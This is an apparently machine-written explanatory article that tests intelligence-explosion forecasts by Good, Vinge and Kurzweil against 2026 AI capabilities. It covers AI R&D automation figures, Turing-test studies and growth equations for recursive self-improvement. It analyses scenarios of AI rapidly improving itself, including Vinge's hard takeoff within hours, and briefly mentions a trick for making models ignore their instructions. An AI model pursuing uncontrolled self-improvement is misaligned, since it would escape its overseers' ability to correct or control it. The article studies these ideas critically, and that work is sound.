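# Testing predictions of an intelligence explosion against current AI capabilities

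## What an intelligence explosion is and what it takes to test the idea

An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI doing the work of improving AI. Nobody has observed one. The idea dates from the 1960s, but for most of the time since then there was little to test it on, because no machine could do a noticeable part of an AI researcher's job. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. It defines an explosion as progress so fast that advances which would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. Chan, Winter and colleagues judged that the productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the level needed to set one off, though newer systems were probably getting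 close.

The systems in question are mostly language models, which are programs that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions, write code and operate other software. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models with one another and from year to year. An evaluation is any organised attempt to find out what a model can do or tends to do. It may use a benchmark, or a trial in which people do their real work with and without the model.

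### Good's argument

The name comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician and statistician. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. The argument then goes:

1. People build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities at which it surpasses them.
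3. So it can design a better machine than any human could.
4. The better machine is a better designer too, so the step repeats, and machines leave human intelligence far behind.

Good only implied the repetition. Toby Ord (2026) of Oxford University describes it explicitly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where one AI creates a second, which creates a third, and so on, each better than the last at AI research, among other things. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) clarifies the logic by separating machines more intelligent than any human from machines as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He places the explosion in the step from the first to the second, and adds the proviso "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention.

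Good's reasoning doesn't specify how large each improvement is or how long it takes. A machine that can design a better one might manage an improvement of 50% or of 0.1%, in a week or in ten years, and all four steps would still hold. Chalmers gives an example with specific numbers. Suppose an AI designer needs two years of its own working time to produce a successor that thinks twice as fast. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to four, so within four years there would be infinitely many generations. Mathematicians call this a singularity, meaning that a quantity goes to infinity at a finite time. Chalmers notes that physics rules out the infinite part, and Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field believes in it. The example also assumes that every doubling takes the same two years of working time,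 which is much more open to dispute.

Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. None did, which is evidence against his timing but little evidence against the mechanism, because it would work the same way whenever it started.

### Vinge and Kurzweil

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction author, used "singularity" to mean the upheaval that follows the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He predicted that progress driven by such an intelligence would be much faster, including progress in making still more intelligent minds. AI is only one of his routes to superhuman intelligence. The others are large computer networks, very close links between people and computers, and biological enhancement. Without superhuman intelligence, Vinge expected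 a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, bases his predictions on the history of technology as a whole. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next, and that when one technique reaches its limits, another takes over. He expects this trend to produce machine intelligence beyond the human level, and people to merge with it. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) describes the Singularity as a future period of change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, though growth rates stay finite throughout.

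The two hypotheses share a word, and people often treat them as one. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the views of Kurzweil, Vinge and Good into three schools and pointed out that their strong forms contradict one another. If technology follows smooth curves that allow precise long-range forecasts, superhuman designers cannot also bend those curves sharply upwards. A steady continuation of the old trend therefore supports Kurzweil's forecasts but is not evidence that AI has started to drive its own progress.

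### Four claims that people run together

The process Good described is now usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then do the same, with or without human help. Ord's use of the term is just as broad and includes cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains quickly fade. Some definitions require more. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed method, from a strong form, in which it gets better at improving. It concludes that no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong form. Under the broad definition, recursive self-improvement is already happening, but that does not mean an explosion will ever occur.

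Someone who says that an explosion is coming is usually making four claims at once:

1. AI becomes able to do AI research.
2. Using it speeds that research up.
3. The gains outrun the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.
4. The resulting acceleration lasts long enough to transform the world.

*RE-Bench* and *PaperBench*, two of the benchmarks listed in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), measure how well AI can conduct machine-learning research. Uplift studies test whether AI makes researchers faster by comparing people's productivity with and without AI tools. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmark results may not reflect how much automation actually occurs or what its consequences are. For example, a laboratory with a model that codes very well can still wait just as long for its experiments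 to finish.

Figures from inside the companies come closer to testing the idea, but they still don't show whether progress is speeding up. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, the AI company Anthropic reports that AI did 1% of its research and development work under only broad human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. That is strong evidence of ability. On speed, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that further automation may simply be needed to maintain the current pace. If it turned out that Anthropic's models had improved no faster over those months than before, the 26% would even be evidence against a speed-up, because the company would have handed over a quarter of the work without progressing any faster.

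Faster research is also not enough for AI progress to keep accelerating. Suppose that each generation of AI doubles the speed at which a laboratory works, and that the first generation took 12 months to build. If each new generation needs one and a half times as much research as the one before, the intervals are 12, 9 and just under 7 months, so progress accelerates. If each needs three times as much, the intervals are 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows down. An uplift study would find the same doubling of research speed in both cases, but ideas get harder to find more quickly in the second. Researchers summarise the balance between the speedup and the rising difficulty in a number called the returns to research (*r*). When *r* is above 1, progress can keep accelerating.

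*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) accepts that an initial speed-up may fade if the feedback loop is too weak, but still counts a large enough one-off jump in pace as an intelligence explosion. It sets no minimum speed, because any exact cut-off would be "fairly arbitrary". A one-off jump doesn't meet the definition at the start of this section, because nothing keeps the acceleration going. Some disagreements about whether an explosion is likely may result from this difference in definition. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving systems, cautions that a system can keep producing better AI agents by a fixed method, and that this alone doesn't show that it has become better at producing improvements.

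Acceleration can also be real but short-lived. Ord compares the early part of an explosion to the bottom of an S-shaped curve, which looks explosive until it nears some limit and flattens. The change could be enormous if that limit were a million times today's level, but not if it were only three times. Even if AI became generally superhuman, it might not speed up other technology much, because physical experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation take time. Chan, Winter and colleagues allow for this possibility, though they take the prospect of an explosion very seriously.

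Evidence for an early claim therefore rules out only one way the explosion could fail to happen. Suppose someone gives each of the four claims an 80% chance, provided the ones before it hold. The probability that all four hold is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Becoming certain that AI can do AI research raises this to 51%, a modest increase. Evidence for a later claim does more to support the earlier ones. If AI-driven acceleration had visibly transformed the world, nobody would need a benchmark to establish that AI could do the research.

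### Linear, exponential and super-exponential growth

AI was progressing quickly well before AI systems did much of the work of developing it, so rapid progress alone is weak evidence of an intelligence explosion. The shape of the growth matters more. Linear growth adds the same amount each year, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each year. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate rises over time, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

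| Year | Linear (add 1) | Exponential (multiply by 2) | Super-exponential (multiply by 2, then 3, then 4, …) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 |

After one year the three columns are identical. After two, the gap between 4 and 6 could easily be measurement error. By year five the columns are easy to tell apart, but a test that only works that late is not much use as a warning. The last column stays finite at every date, so super-exponential growth need not involve a mathematical singularity.

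Exponential growth is normal in AI and does not require an intelligence explosion. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) multiplies three trends: the compute (computing power) that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on compute about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much AI performance one gets from a given amount of compute, about threefold. The product is roughly elevenfold growth a year, which the paper rounds down to tenfold.

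Even if the growth rate were rising, we would still not know the cause. Kurzweil found that computer speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. That growth was super-exponential even though human engineers were in charge. An acceleration is evidence for Good's mechanism only if there is some reason to think that AI's own research work produced it.

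### From a vague sentence to a score

A prediction about an intelligence explosion becomes testable in five steps:

1. State the prediction, including which of the four claims it concerns.
2. Choose an observable, something that people can actually measure.
3. Fix a threshold and a date.
4. Ask what one would expect to see if a rival hypothesis were true.
5. Only then look at the data.

The threshold has to be set before looking at the data because anyone who has already seen the data can find a threshold that they just pass or just miss. It is also easy to forget to compare the prediction with a rival hypothesis. An observation that is equally likely with or without an explosion under way cannot help decide between the two, however striking it looks.

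The prediction "AI will soon improve itself" is too vague to test. On a weak reading it is already true, because AI has helped to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices and to write the code for new AI systems. Ord counts both as minor examples of AI contributing to its own development. On the stronger reading used by Zhang and colleagues, it has yet to happen convincingly. "Soon" is a bigger problem, because it sets no date by which the prediction could be judged false. A testable version has to make one specific claim, such as that using AI for AI research will at least double the pace of AI progress.

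Testing predictions about the pace of progress requires something measurable. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest improvements in algorithmic efficiency as one indicator. One can measure these by tracking how much training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed score on a given benchmark. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed has fallen about threefold a year, and another estimate, from a different method, of about sixfold a year.

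Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if the requirement normally falls threefold a year, it must now fall 3 × 3 = 9-fold. If it normally fell sixfold, the threshold would be 36-fold, and a ninefold fall would be only about 1.2 times the normal pace. The same measurement could pass or fail depending on the baseline, so testers have to fix the baseline beforehand and use the same method for both periods. A doubling is still far short of an explosion. At ten times the normal pace, a requirement that normally falls threefold a year would fall about 59,000-fold, and a single benchmark probably couldn't measure a change that large.

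As for rivals, the obvious one is that companies hired more researchers or bought more compute for experiments. Either could double the pace without any help from AI. So the prediction should include a condition on those inputs:

> During 2028, the training compute needed to reach a stated score on a named benchmark will fall at least ninefold, compared with threefold a year in the baseline period, measured by the same method, while research staff and the compute for their experiments grow no faster than they did in that period.

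A sevenfold fall would be a remarkable acceleration of about 1.8, but the prediction would still be wrong. If staff or experimental compute grew faster than the condition allows, the test would be void and a new one would be needed. A pass would support the claim about speed, though a lucky discovery by human researchers could also produce one exceptional year. Testing the claim that gains outpace rising difficulty would take at least one more measurement. Under the same conditions, the fall in 2029 would have to be larger than the fall in 2028. If the 2029 fall were only fivefold, AI might well have sped up research, but the effect would have faded.

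## What Vinge and Kurzweil predicted, and how the predictions have fared

Vinge and Kurzweil gave dates for their predictions, so the predictions are easier to check than Good's argument. Some of the dates have passed, two fall within the next four years, and one is almost two decades away. They predicted an upheaval they called the Singularity, so a correct prediction doesn't by itself show that AI is speeding up its own development.

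### Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named specific years because AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising success within thirty years, and a forecast whose date keeps moving can't be tested. He based the range largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which matters for all of his routes to greater-than-human intelligence except biological enhancement.

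Vinge (2008) repeated these dates in *Signs of the Singularity*, an essay for IEEE Spectrum, on the condition that no catastrophe intervened. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) gave the same years in answer to friends who were asking whether the singularity was on schedule. The notes describe the predicted beings as ones that "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension".

No AI system meets that description in December 2026. At Anthropic, for example, people still led or closely supervised about three quarters of the research and development work in August. The prediction could still come true, but the years that have passed count against it. Suppose that someone in 1993 had given a 90% chance to the window, spread evenly over its 26 calendar years, and 10% to later or never. The first 22 of those years are almost over. Of the original probability, about 14 percentage points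 remain for 2027 to 2030 and 10 for later or never, so the chance of an arrival by 2030 drops from 90% to about 58%. This calculation ignores what people have learned about AI since 1993, much of which makes an arrival by 2030 more likely.

Vinge's prediction is harder to judge because it includes several routes. His 2008 essay adds one he called Digital Gaia, in which the world's embedded microprocessors together amount to a superhuman being. He also conceded there that if humanity and its networks became superhuman together, people might still argue about whether the singularity had happened. In 1993, he already thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. On a loose reading, then, the singularity happened before the period Vinge predicted for it. The AI route is easier to test and is the closest to Good's mechanism.

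### Symptoms of approach

Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs, until only a small and shrinking elite did truly productive work. He also expected new ideas to spread faster, and creative people in general to run into the "opaque wall across the future" that science fiction writers already faced.

Automation has reached higher-level jobs much as Vinge expected. His examples from 1993 were symbolic mathematics programs and computer-aided design, which took over drudgery, and AI now writes most of its developers' code. Labour-market data would be needed to tell whether the technological unemployment he predicted has followed. AI that improved steadily under human direction would also take over higher-level jobs.

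Vinge's claim about ideas rests on his impression rather than on measurement. He thought radical ideas had once taken decades to enter the general culture and took about eighteen months by 1993, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Even if someone measured this delay and found that it had shrunk, the internet would be enough to explain it.

Writers have continued to imagine life after the singularity. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, estimated that about half of modern interstellar adventure stories had post-human characters somewhere in the background. Many authors felt they had to address the singularity, if only to explain its absence from the story. This is evidence of the idea's popularity, but it is little evidence about machines. In a 2004 talk, just before the predicted window opened, the novelist Bruce Sterling pointed out that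 the world was still intelligible and compared the singularity to a leftover of the 1990s dot-com bubble (Long Now Foundation, 2004).

The 2008 essay offers a more usable sign. It borrows an image from the economist Robin Hanson, in which the tasks that only people can do are dry land and the water rises as machines improve. The land was once a continent, but by the end of the 1900s only an archipelago remained. The sign is whether any island is safe from the water. For this to be a proper test, someone would have to list the remaining tasks in advance, because once a machine can do a task, it is easy to decide that the task never needed much intelligence.

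Vinge also expected the event to be sudden, and thought it might surprise even the researchers who caused it. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) distinguished a soft takeoff from a hard one. A soft takeoff lasts years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. In a passage of the 2008 essay that Gizmodo reprinted, an experiment finally succeeds and transforms the world within hours. To argue that this was possible, Vinge compared it to malicious software such as the Slammer worm, which spread very fast, and to the rise of humans, which was fast compared with anything other animals had done.

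Neither analogy is strong evidence. A worm copies itself but does not become more intelligent, and the rise of humans took far longer than 100 hours. If a hard takeoff has no precursors, an uneventful 2026 is what one would see whether or not one is coming, so current data can provide evidence only about the soft version.

### Signs that the singularity was not coming

In 1993, Vinge also described what the world would look like if the singularity were not going to happen. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design work that increasingly complex hardware required. The world would have very powerful machines but no way to improve them further.

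He added more signs in later talks. In his USENIX notes, he proposed a "counterpoint" to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. The counterpoint is that the usefulness of software rises at most with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of that power would then add at most a fixed amount of usefulness, so exponential growth in hardware would produce at most linear growth in the usefulness of software.

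Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, turns this into a sequence of events under the name "Age of Failed Dreams":

1. Large software projects that try to exploit the new hardware fail, more and more spectacularly.
2. Customers therefore want less of the most advanced hardware.
3. Manufacturers slow their improvement schedules, so Moore's Law fails even though no physical barrier is in sight.
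4. Research in materials science stagnates, partly because it lacks new generations of computers.

Throughout, the writing of software remains a job for software engineers.

Almost none of this has happened. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, compute per dollar is growing 1.5-fold a year, doubling roughly every 21 months, and spending is growing 2.5-fold, so demand for advanced hardware is rising steeply. AI is also taking over the writing of software from engineers.

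Hardware progress seems to have slowed, though. The yearly doubling that Kurzweil found in 2001 gives a factor of about 1,000 over a decade, while 1.5-fold yearly growth gives about 58. The two estimates may not cover the same kinds of hardware, but the difference is large. We can't tell from price data whether the cause is the one Vinge named (design work too complex to automate) or something else, such as transistors nearing their physical limits.

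The absence of these signs makes it much less likely that nobody will ever work out how to write the software. But their absence does not favour an intelligence explosion over steady progress, because both need working software and customers who want more hardware.

### How Kurzweil arrived at 2045

Under Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, the rate of exponential growth should itself keep rising. The slowdown since 2001 is therefore a bigger problem for him than for Vinge, who needed only enough hardware. It matters especially for Kurzweil's best-known date. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation from the book, and with the intermediate arithmetic filled in, it runs as follows:

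1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world was spending more than $10¹¹ a year on computation when Kurzweil wrote, and will spend $10¹² a year by 2030.
3. That is 10⁹ lots of $1,000, so each year's new computers will add 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second. (Kurzweil gives a range that goes up to 10²⁹.)
4. All living human brains together also perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second, or 10¹⁶ for each of ten billion people.
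5. So in the early 2030s, one year's production of computers will match the whole of humanity.
6. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. A year's production will then be 10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.
7. The early 2030s will not be the Singularity, because the expansion of intelligence will not yet be profound enough. A billionfold expansion will be, which gives 2045.

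Step 7 is a guess. AI Impacts finds it unclear why matching the whole of humanity every year would not already be profoundly disruptive, and why the threshold should be a billion. At most, a billion might be an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive ought to have happened.

Step 6 rests on a strong, unstated assumption about the rate of progress. The computing power that $1,000 buys must grow about 4.4-fold every year to go from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ between about 2031 and 2045. The table shows how the date depends on the threshold and the growth rate, assuming that the world reaches step 5 in 2031 and that spending stays at $10¹² a year.

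| Threshold (multiple of all human brains) | Date at 4.4-fold growth a year | Date at 1.5-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 2036 | 2048 |
| A million | 2040 | 2065 |
| A billion | 2045 | 2082 |
| A trillion | 2050 | 2099 |

If the guess in step 7 is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the date moves by less than five years at Kurzweil's growth rate, but by 17 years at the recent rate.

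Total computing power depends on spending as well as price. Counting both, it has been growing about 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75-fold a year, which a defender of 2045 could point out is not far short of 4.4. But most of that growth comes from higher spending. If spending kept growing 2.5-fold a year for 14 more years, it would reach about 370,000 times its current annual level, which no economy could pay for unless it had already been transformed.

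AI Impacts lists some smaller gaps. The calculation compares the computers made in one year with all existing brains, when it should count all existing computers. The conclusion that machines will be better than brains overall is based on a few particular advantages, such as accuracy and the ability to run at peak capacity all the time.

Software is a more serious problem for Kurzweil's argument. He accepted that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient", and expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain. His evidence was that the resolution of brain scanning and the size of brain databases were each doubling about once a year. AI Impacts objects that he never used these trends to estimate a date, so he didn't show that the software would be ready when the hardware was.

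None of the seven steps has AI doing AI research, so even an extraordinary 2045 would not by itself be evidence for Good's mechanism.

### The bet on a Turing test by 2029

Kurzweil's nearer prediction is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. A judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. Turing left most of the details open, so when Mitchell Kapor, a computing pioneer, bet $20,000 against Kurzweil, the two had to agree on rules. Kurzweil (2002) published them in *A wager on the Turing test*.

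A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil or someone he designates takes one seat, Kapor or a designee takes another, and the two of them choose the third member. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge then interviews all four candidates, the three foils and the computer, for two hours each by text message. One trial therefore contains 24 hours of interviews. Candidates may invent their life histories. To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

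- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the three foils.

Even a computer that imitated people perfectly could easily fail the second condition. If judges ranked it no differently from the people, it would finish in the top half of the four only about half of the time, or slightly more often because ties count in its favour. A single failure would therefore be weak evidence about the machine's ability.

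Repeated attempts, on the other hand, make it more likely that a machine passes by chance. The rules allow several sessions before the final one in 2029, if whoever requests a session secures the funding, and each session contains at least three trials. The general rules don't specify how many of those trials the computer has to pass. A machine with a 20% chance of passing each attempt would have a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

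The bet is still open. Barnett (2020) asked on the forecasting site Metaculus whether an AI would pass the Turing test under these rules before 2030, and 525 forecasters put the chance at 85%.

### What recent Turing tests have found

The most careful tests so far are much shorter than the one in the bet. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. An interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then judged which was the person. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the person. At 50%, interrogators do no better than chance.

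Some of the language models received only brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as a check on the interrogators.

| System | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific |
|---|---|---|
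| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, brief instructions | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, brief instructions | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, brief instructions | 17% | 25% |

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa both passed by the usual standard, but only with the persona. People wrote that persona, so they deserve part of the credit. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out what that would take.

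Because five-minute games are short, with a median of only eight messages, Jones and Bergen ran 396 more games of fifteen minutes each with GPT-5 and LLaMa. UC San Diego reports that models passed as human in these longer conversations too. Kurzweil kept to his prediction of 2029 in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Ray Kurzweil*, and doubted that fifteen minutes was enough. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) recounts that he also declined to count Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that passed a looser test in 2014, and that he expected a long period of dubious claims.

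A Finnish experiment comes closer to the bet in length. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, set no time limit, and games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because it had probably been trained on relatively little Finnish, and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They gave the model the description of the experiment that participants received and let it write its own instructions, rather than writing a persona for it. They added only a rule that its answers should be about as long as the human ones.

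In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The model passed, contrary to the prediction Segersven and Henttonen had registered beforehand. But with only 36 games, the result is compatible with judges being right about two-thirds of the time. Although the games were long, judges typically asked only five questions, partly because each was answering another judge's questions at the same time.

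In other experiments, people could usually tell AI systems from humans. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) tested GPT-4 with no time limit, and only one participant mistook it for the human. Participants needed more than five minutes to decide, which suggests that short limits may explain some of the passes in other experiments. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people told AI systems from humans with 72% accuracy. The AI systems' messages were more than three times as long as the human ones, which could have given the systems away, although accuracy varied little between models that wrote at very different lengths. Passing as human is harder still in speech. *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that listeners took the best system for a person 38% of the time in English, compared with 87% for real speakers.

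So the outcome depends heavily on the instructions, the medium and the judges. *Who are you?* (2026) cites an earlier test in which judges talked to one partner at a time and recognised real people as human in only 66% of games. Judges also look for the wrong things. In the Finnish study, judges who relied on language cues, such as slang or a missing comma, were wrong much more often than right, while those who probed the known weaknesses of language models did better. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick for making a model ignore its instructions, but few did either.

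GPT-4.5's overall win rate was 73%, but *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that a machine should never do better than 50%, and that a higher rate is a sign of a faulty experiment. A perfect copy of a person would score 50%. At 73%, the interrogators were detecting a real difference between the two witnesses but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. The experiment may still be sound, since it may accurately show how people imagine machines. But the result suggests that better-informed judges could reverse it. In the bet, the judges will have two hours with each candidate, and Kapor's side will have a say in choosing the judges.

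Kurzweil has a good chance of winning the bet, but not for the reasons he gave. He expected the machine to come from reverse engineering the brain, but language models came from training on huge amounts of text. Passing the Turing test also wouldn't show that AI progress was accelerating. Bergen thinks the test increasingly measures how humanlike a system is, and GPT-4.5 won largely by making human mistakes.

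### Why the scores for Kurzweil's record differ

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the world of 2009 in detail, so many of his predictions can be checked at once. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, the journalist John Rennie reports that Kurzweil himself rated 89 of 108 predictions "entirely correct" by the end of 2009. Kurzweil rated another 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, 3 partially correct, 2 about ten years off, and 1 wrong. Counting the first two groups as successes gives a success rate of 94%.

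Rennie thought the scoring was far too generous. Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, and defended this by saying that many or most chips already used vertical stacking. A 2008 market survey projected that such chips would make up only about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest even by 2015. Kurzweil had also predicted that displays in eyeglasses would project images into people's eyes, and counted this as correct because some such displays existed.

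Some predictions came true but weren't much of an achievement. In 2005 Kurzweil predicted that computers would disappear by 2010, becoming small enough to embed in clothing and surroundings. Rennie observes that if smartphones count, the prediction was already true when Kurzweil made it. Kurzweil's 1990 prediction that society would use online services every day was more impressive, since only about two million people had internet access then. But the French were already using almost three million terminals for such services in 1987.

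Stuart Armstrong tried to get a more neutral score in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He divided the same book into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to rate each one as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Nine people volunteered directly with him, and a separate group worked through Youtopia, a volunteering website.

| Who scored the 2009 predictions | Number of predictions | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
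|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% | 57% |

Part of the gap comes from how the statements were counted. If several statements depend on one another and the first is false, someone who counts them separately records several failures where Kurzweil might record one. But even if all 64 extra statements on Armstrong's list were false and Kurzweil graded the other 108 correctly, 102 of the 172 statements, or 59%, would be true. So at least a third of the gap between 94% and 42% must come from people judging the same statements differently.

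Commenters on Armstrong's post suggested several reasons why Kurzweil and the volunteers rated the predictions differently. Words like "common" and "typical" have no fixed meaning, and Kurzweil naturally read his own words charitably. He may have believed that some technologies were more widespread than they were, while the volunteers may not have known about the newest ones. Kurzweil's figure of 94% also includes 13 predictions that were only going to come true after their deadline. Without them, it falls to 82%.

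In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, asking 34 volunteers to rate 105 statements. The predictions did considerably worse this time, with volunteers rating them plainly false more than half the time. One reader who compared the two sets noticed that Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology, such as carbon nanotube chips, and did much better on software, including speech recognition and machine translation.

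Whether 30% or 42% is a poor record depends on how well guesswork would have done. Armstrong thought it would have done much worse, because many of the predictions were specific, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who is very bad at assessing himself. Others objected that nobody knew what guesswork would have scored. The book also contains safe predictions, for example that local roads would still be mostly conventional in 2009. It is very hard to reconstruct afterwards what would have seemed obvious. One commenter proposed asking non-experts, when a forecast is made, which parts they agree with, and later comparing their record with the forecaster's. Another reader remembered doing something similar in high school when the book came out, noting in the margins whether they agreed with each prediction, but one person's notes would be a weak baseline.

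### Scoring the predictions again

The table below scores the predictions about the Singularity with these problems in mind. Each row contains one claim, judged by its plain wording and original date. In place of the missing baseline, the last column shows whether steady progress would have led to the same prediction.

| Prediction | Date | Due yet? | Verdict in December 2026 | Would steady progress predict it too? |
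|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than-human intelligence (Vinge) | 2005–2030 | No | Not yet | Possibly, but with no reason to expect it by 2030 |
| Automation of ever higher-level jobs (Vinge) | Before the singularity | Yes, if the window is right | Happening in programming and AI research | Yes |
| Ideas spread ever faster (Vinge) | Before the singularity | Yes, if the window is right | No agreed measure | Yes |
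| Writers can't see ahead (Vinge) | Before the singularity | Yes, if the window is right | No agreed measure | Yes |
| Transformation within days or hours (Vinge) | By 2030 | No | Not observed | No |
| *Sign of failure:* hardware levels off (Vinge) | Early 2000s | Yes | Did not happen, though growth seems slower than in 2001 | Yes, it predicts continued growth |
| *Sign of failure:* demand for advanced hardware falls (Vinge) | None | No date | The opposite has happened | Yes, it predicts rising demand |
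| A computer passes the Turing test under the rules of the bet (Kurzweil) | End of 2029 | No | Not yet, but models have passed shorter tests | Yes |
| $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second (Kurzweil) | Mid-2040s | No | Far behind the pace required | No |
| The Singularity (Kurzweil) | 2045 | No | Too early to judge | No |

Every prediction by Vinge or Kurzweil that has clearly held up has a "yes" in the last column, so these successes give little reason to favor an intelligence explosion over steady progress. The predictions that could distinguish between the two are not yet due, except for the one about cheap computing, which is faring badly. Neither Vinge nor Kurzweil predicted how much faster AI should improve once it does a given share of the research, which would be the most useful number to compare with current data.

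## Writing the hypothesis as an equation with a threshold

Vinge described only in words how smarter machines would speed up progress, and Kurzweil's equations for accelerating growth concern the world's knowledge as a whole. Growth models of AI research supply a rule that links how good AI is to how fast it improves. Let *A* be the level of AI technology, measured for instance by algorithmic efficiency, and let d*A*/d*t* be the speed at which *A* is rising at a given moment. The simplest rule is:

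> dA/dt = k × A^p

The constant *k* sets the overall speed. The growth exponent, *p*, determines how much one improvement speeds up the next. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, k × A^(p−1), which can behave in three ways as *A* rises:

- If *p* is below 1, the percentage rate falls, so each doubling takes longer than the last.
- If *p* equals 1, the percentage rate stays the same, and growth is exponential.
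- If *p* is above 1, the percentage rate rises. Each doubling takes less time than the last, and *A* goes to infinity at a finite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

"Runaway" here means that *p* is above 1 when AI does the research. A chart that curves upwards is not enough to show this. At *p* = ½, for example, *A* grows with the square of time, which curves upwards but is slower than exponential.

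### Deriving the exponent

Ord builds *p* out of two effects that people can try to measure. The starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces technology:

> dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here *L* is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for its productivity. The other two symbols stand for the obstacles that researchers face.

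λ (lambda) measures duplicated effort. Researchers who work at the same time get in one another's way and make the same discoveries, so λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2^0.7, or about 1.62, instead of 2.

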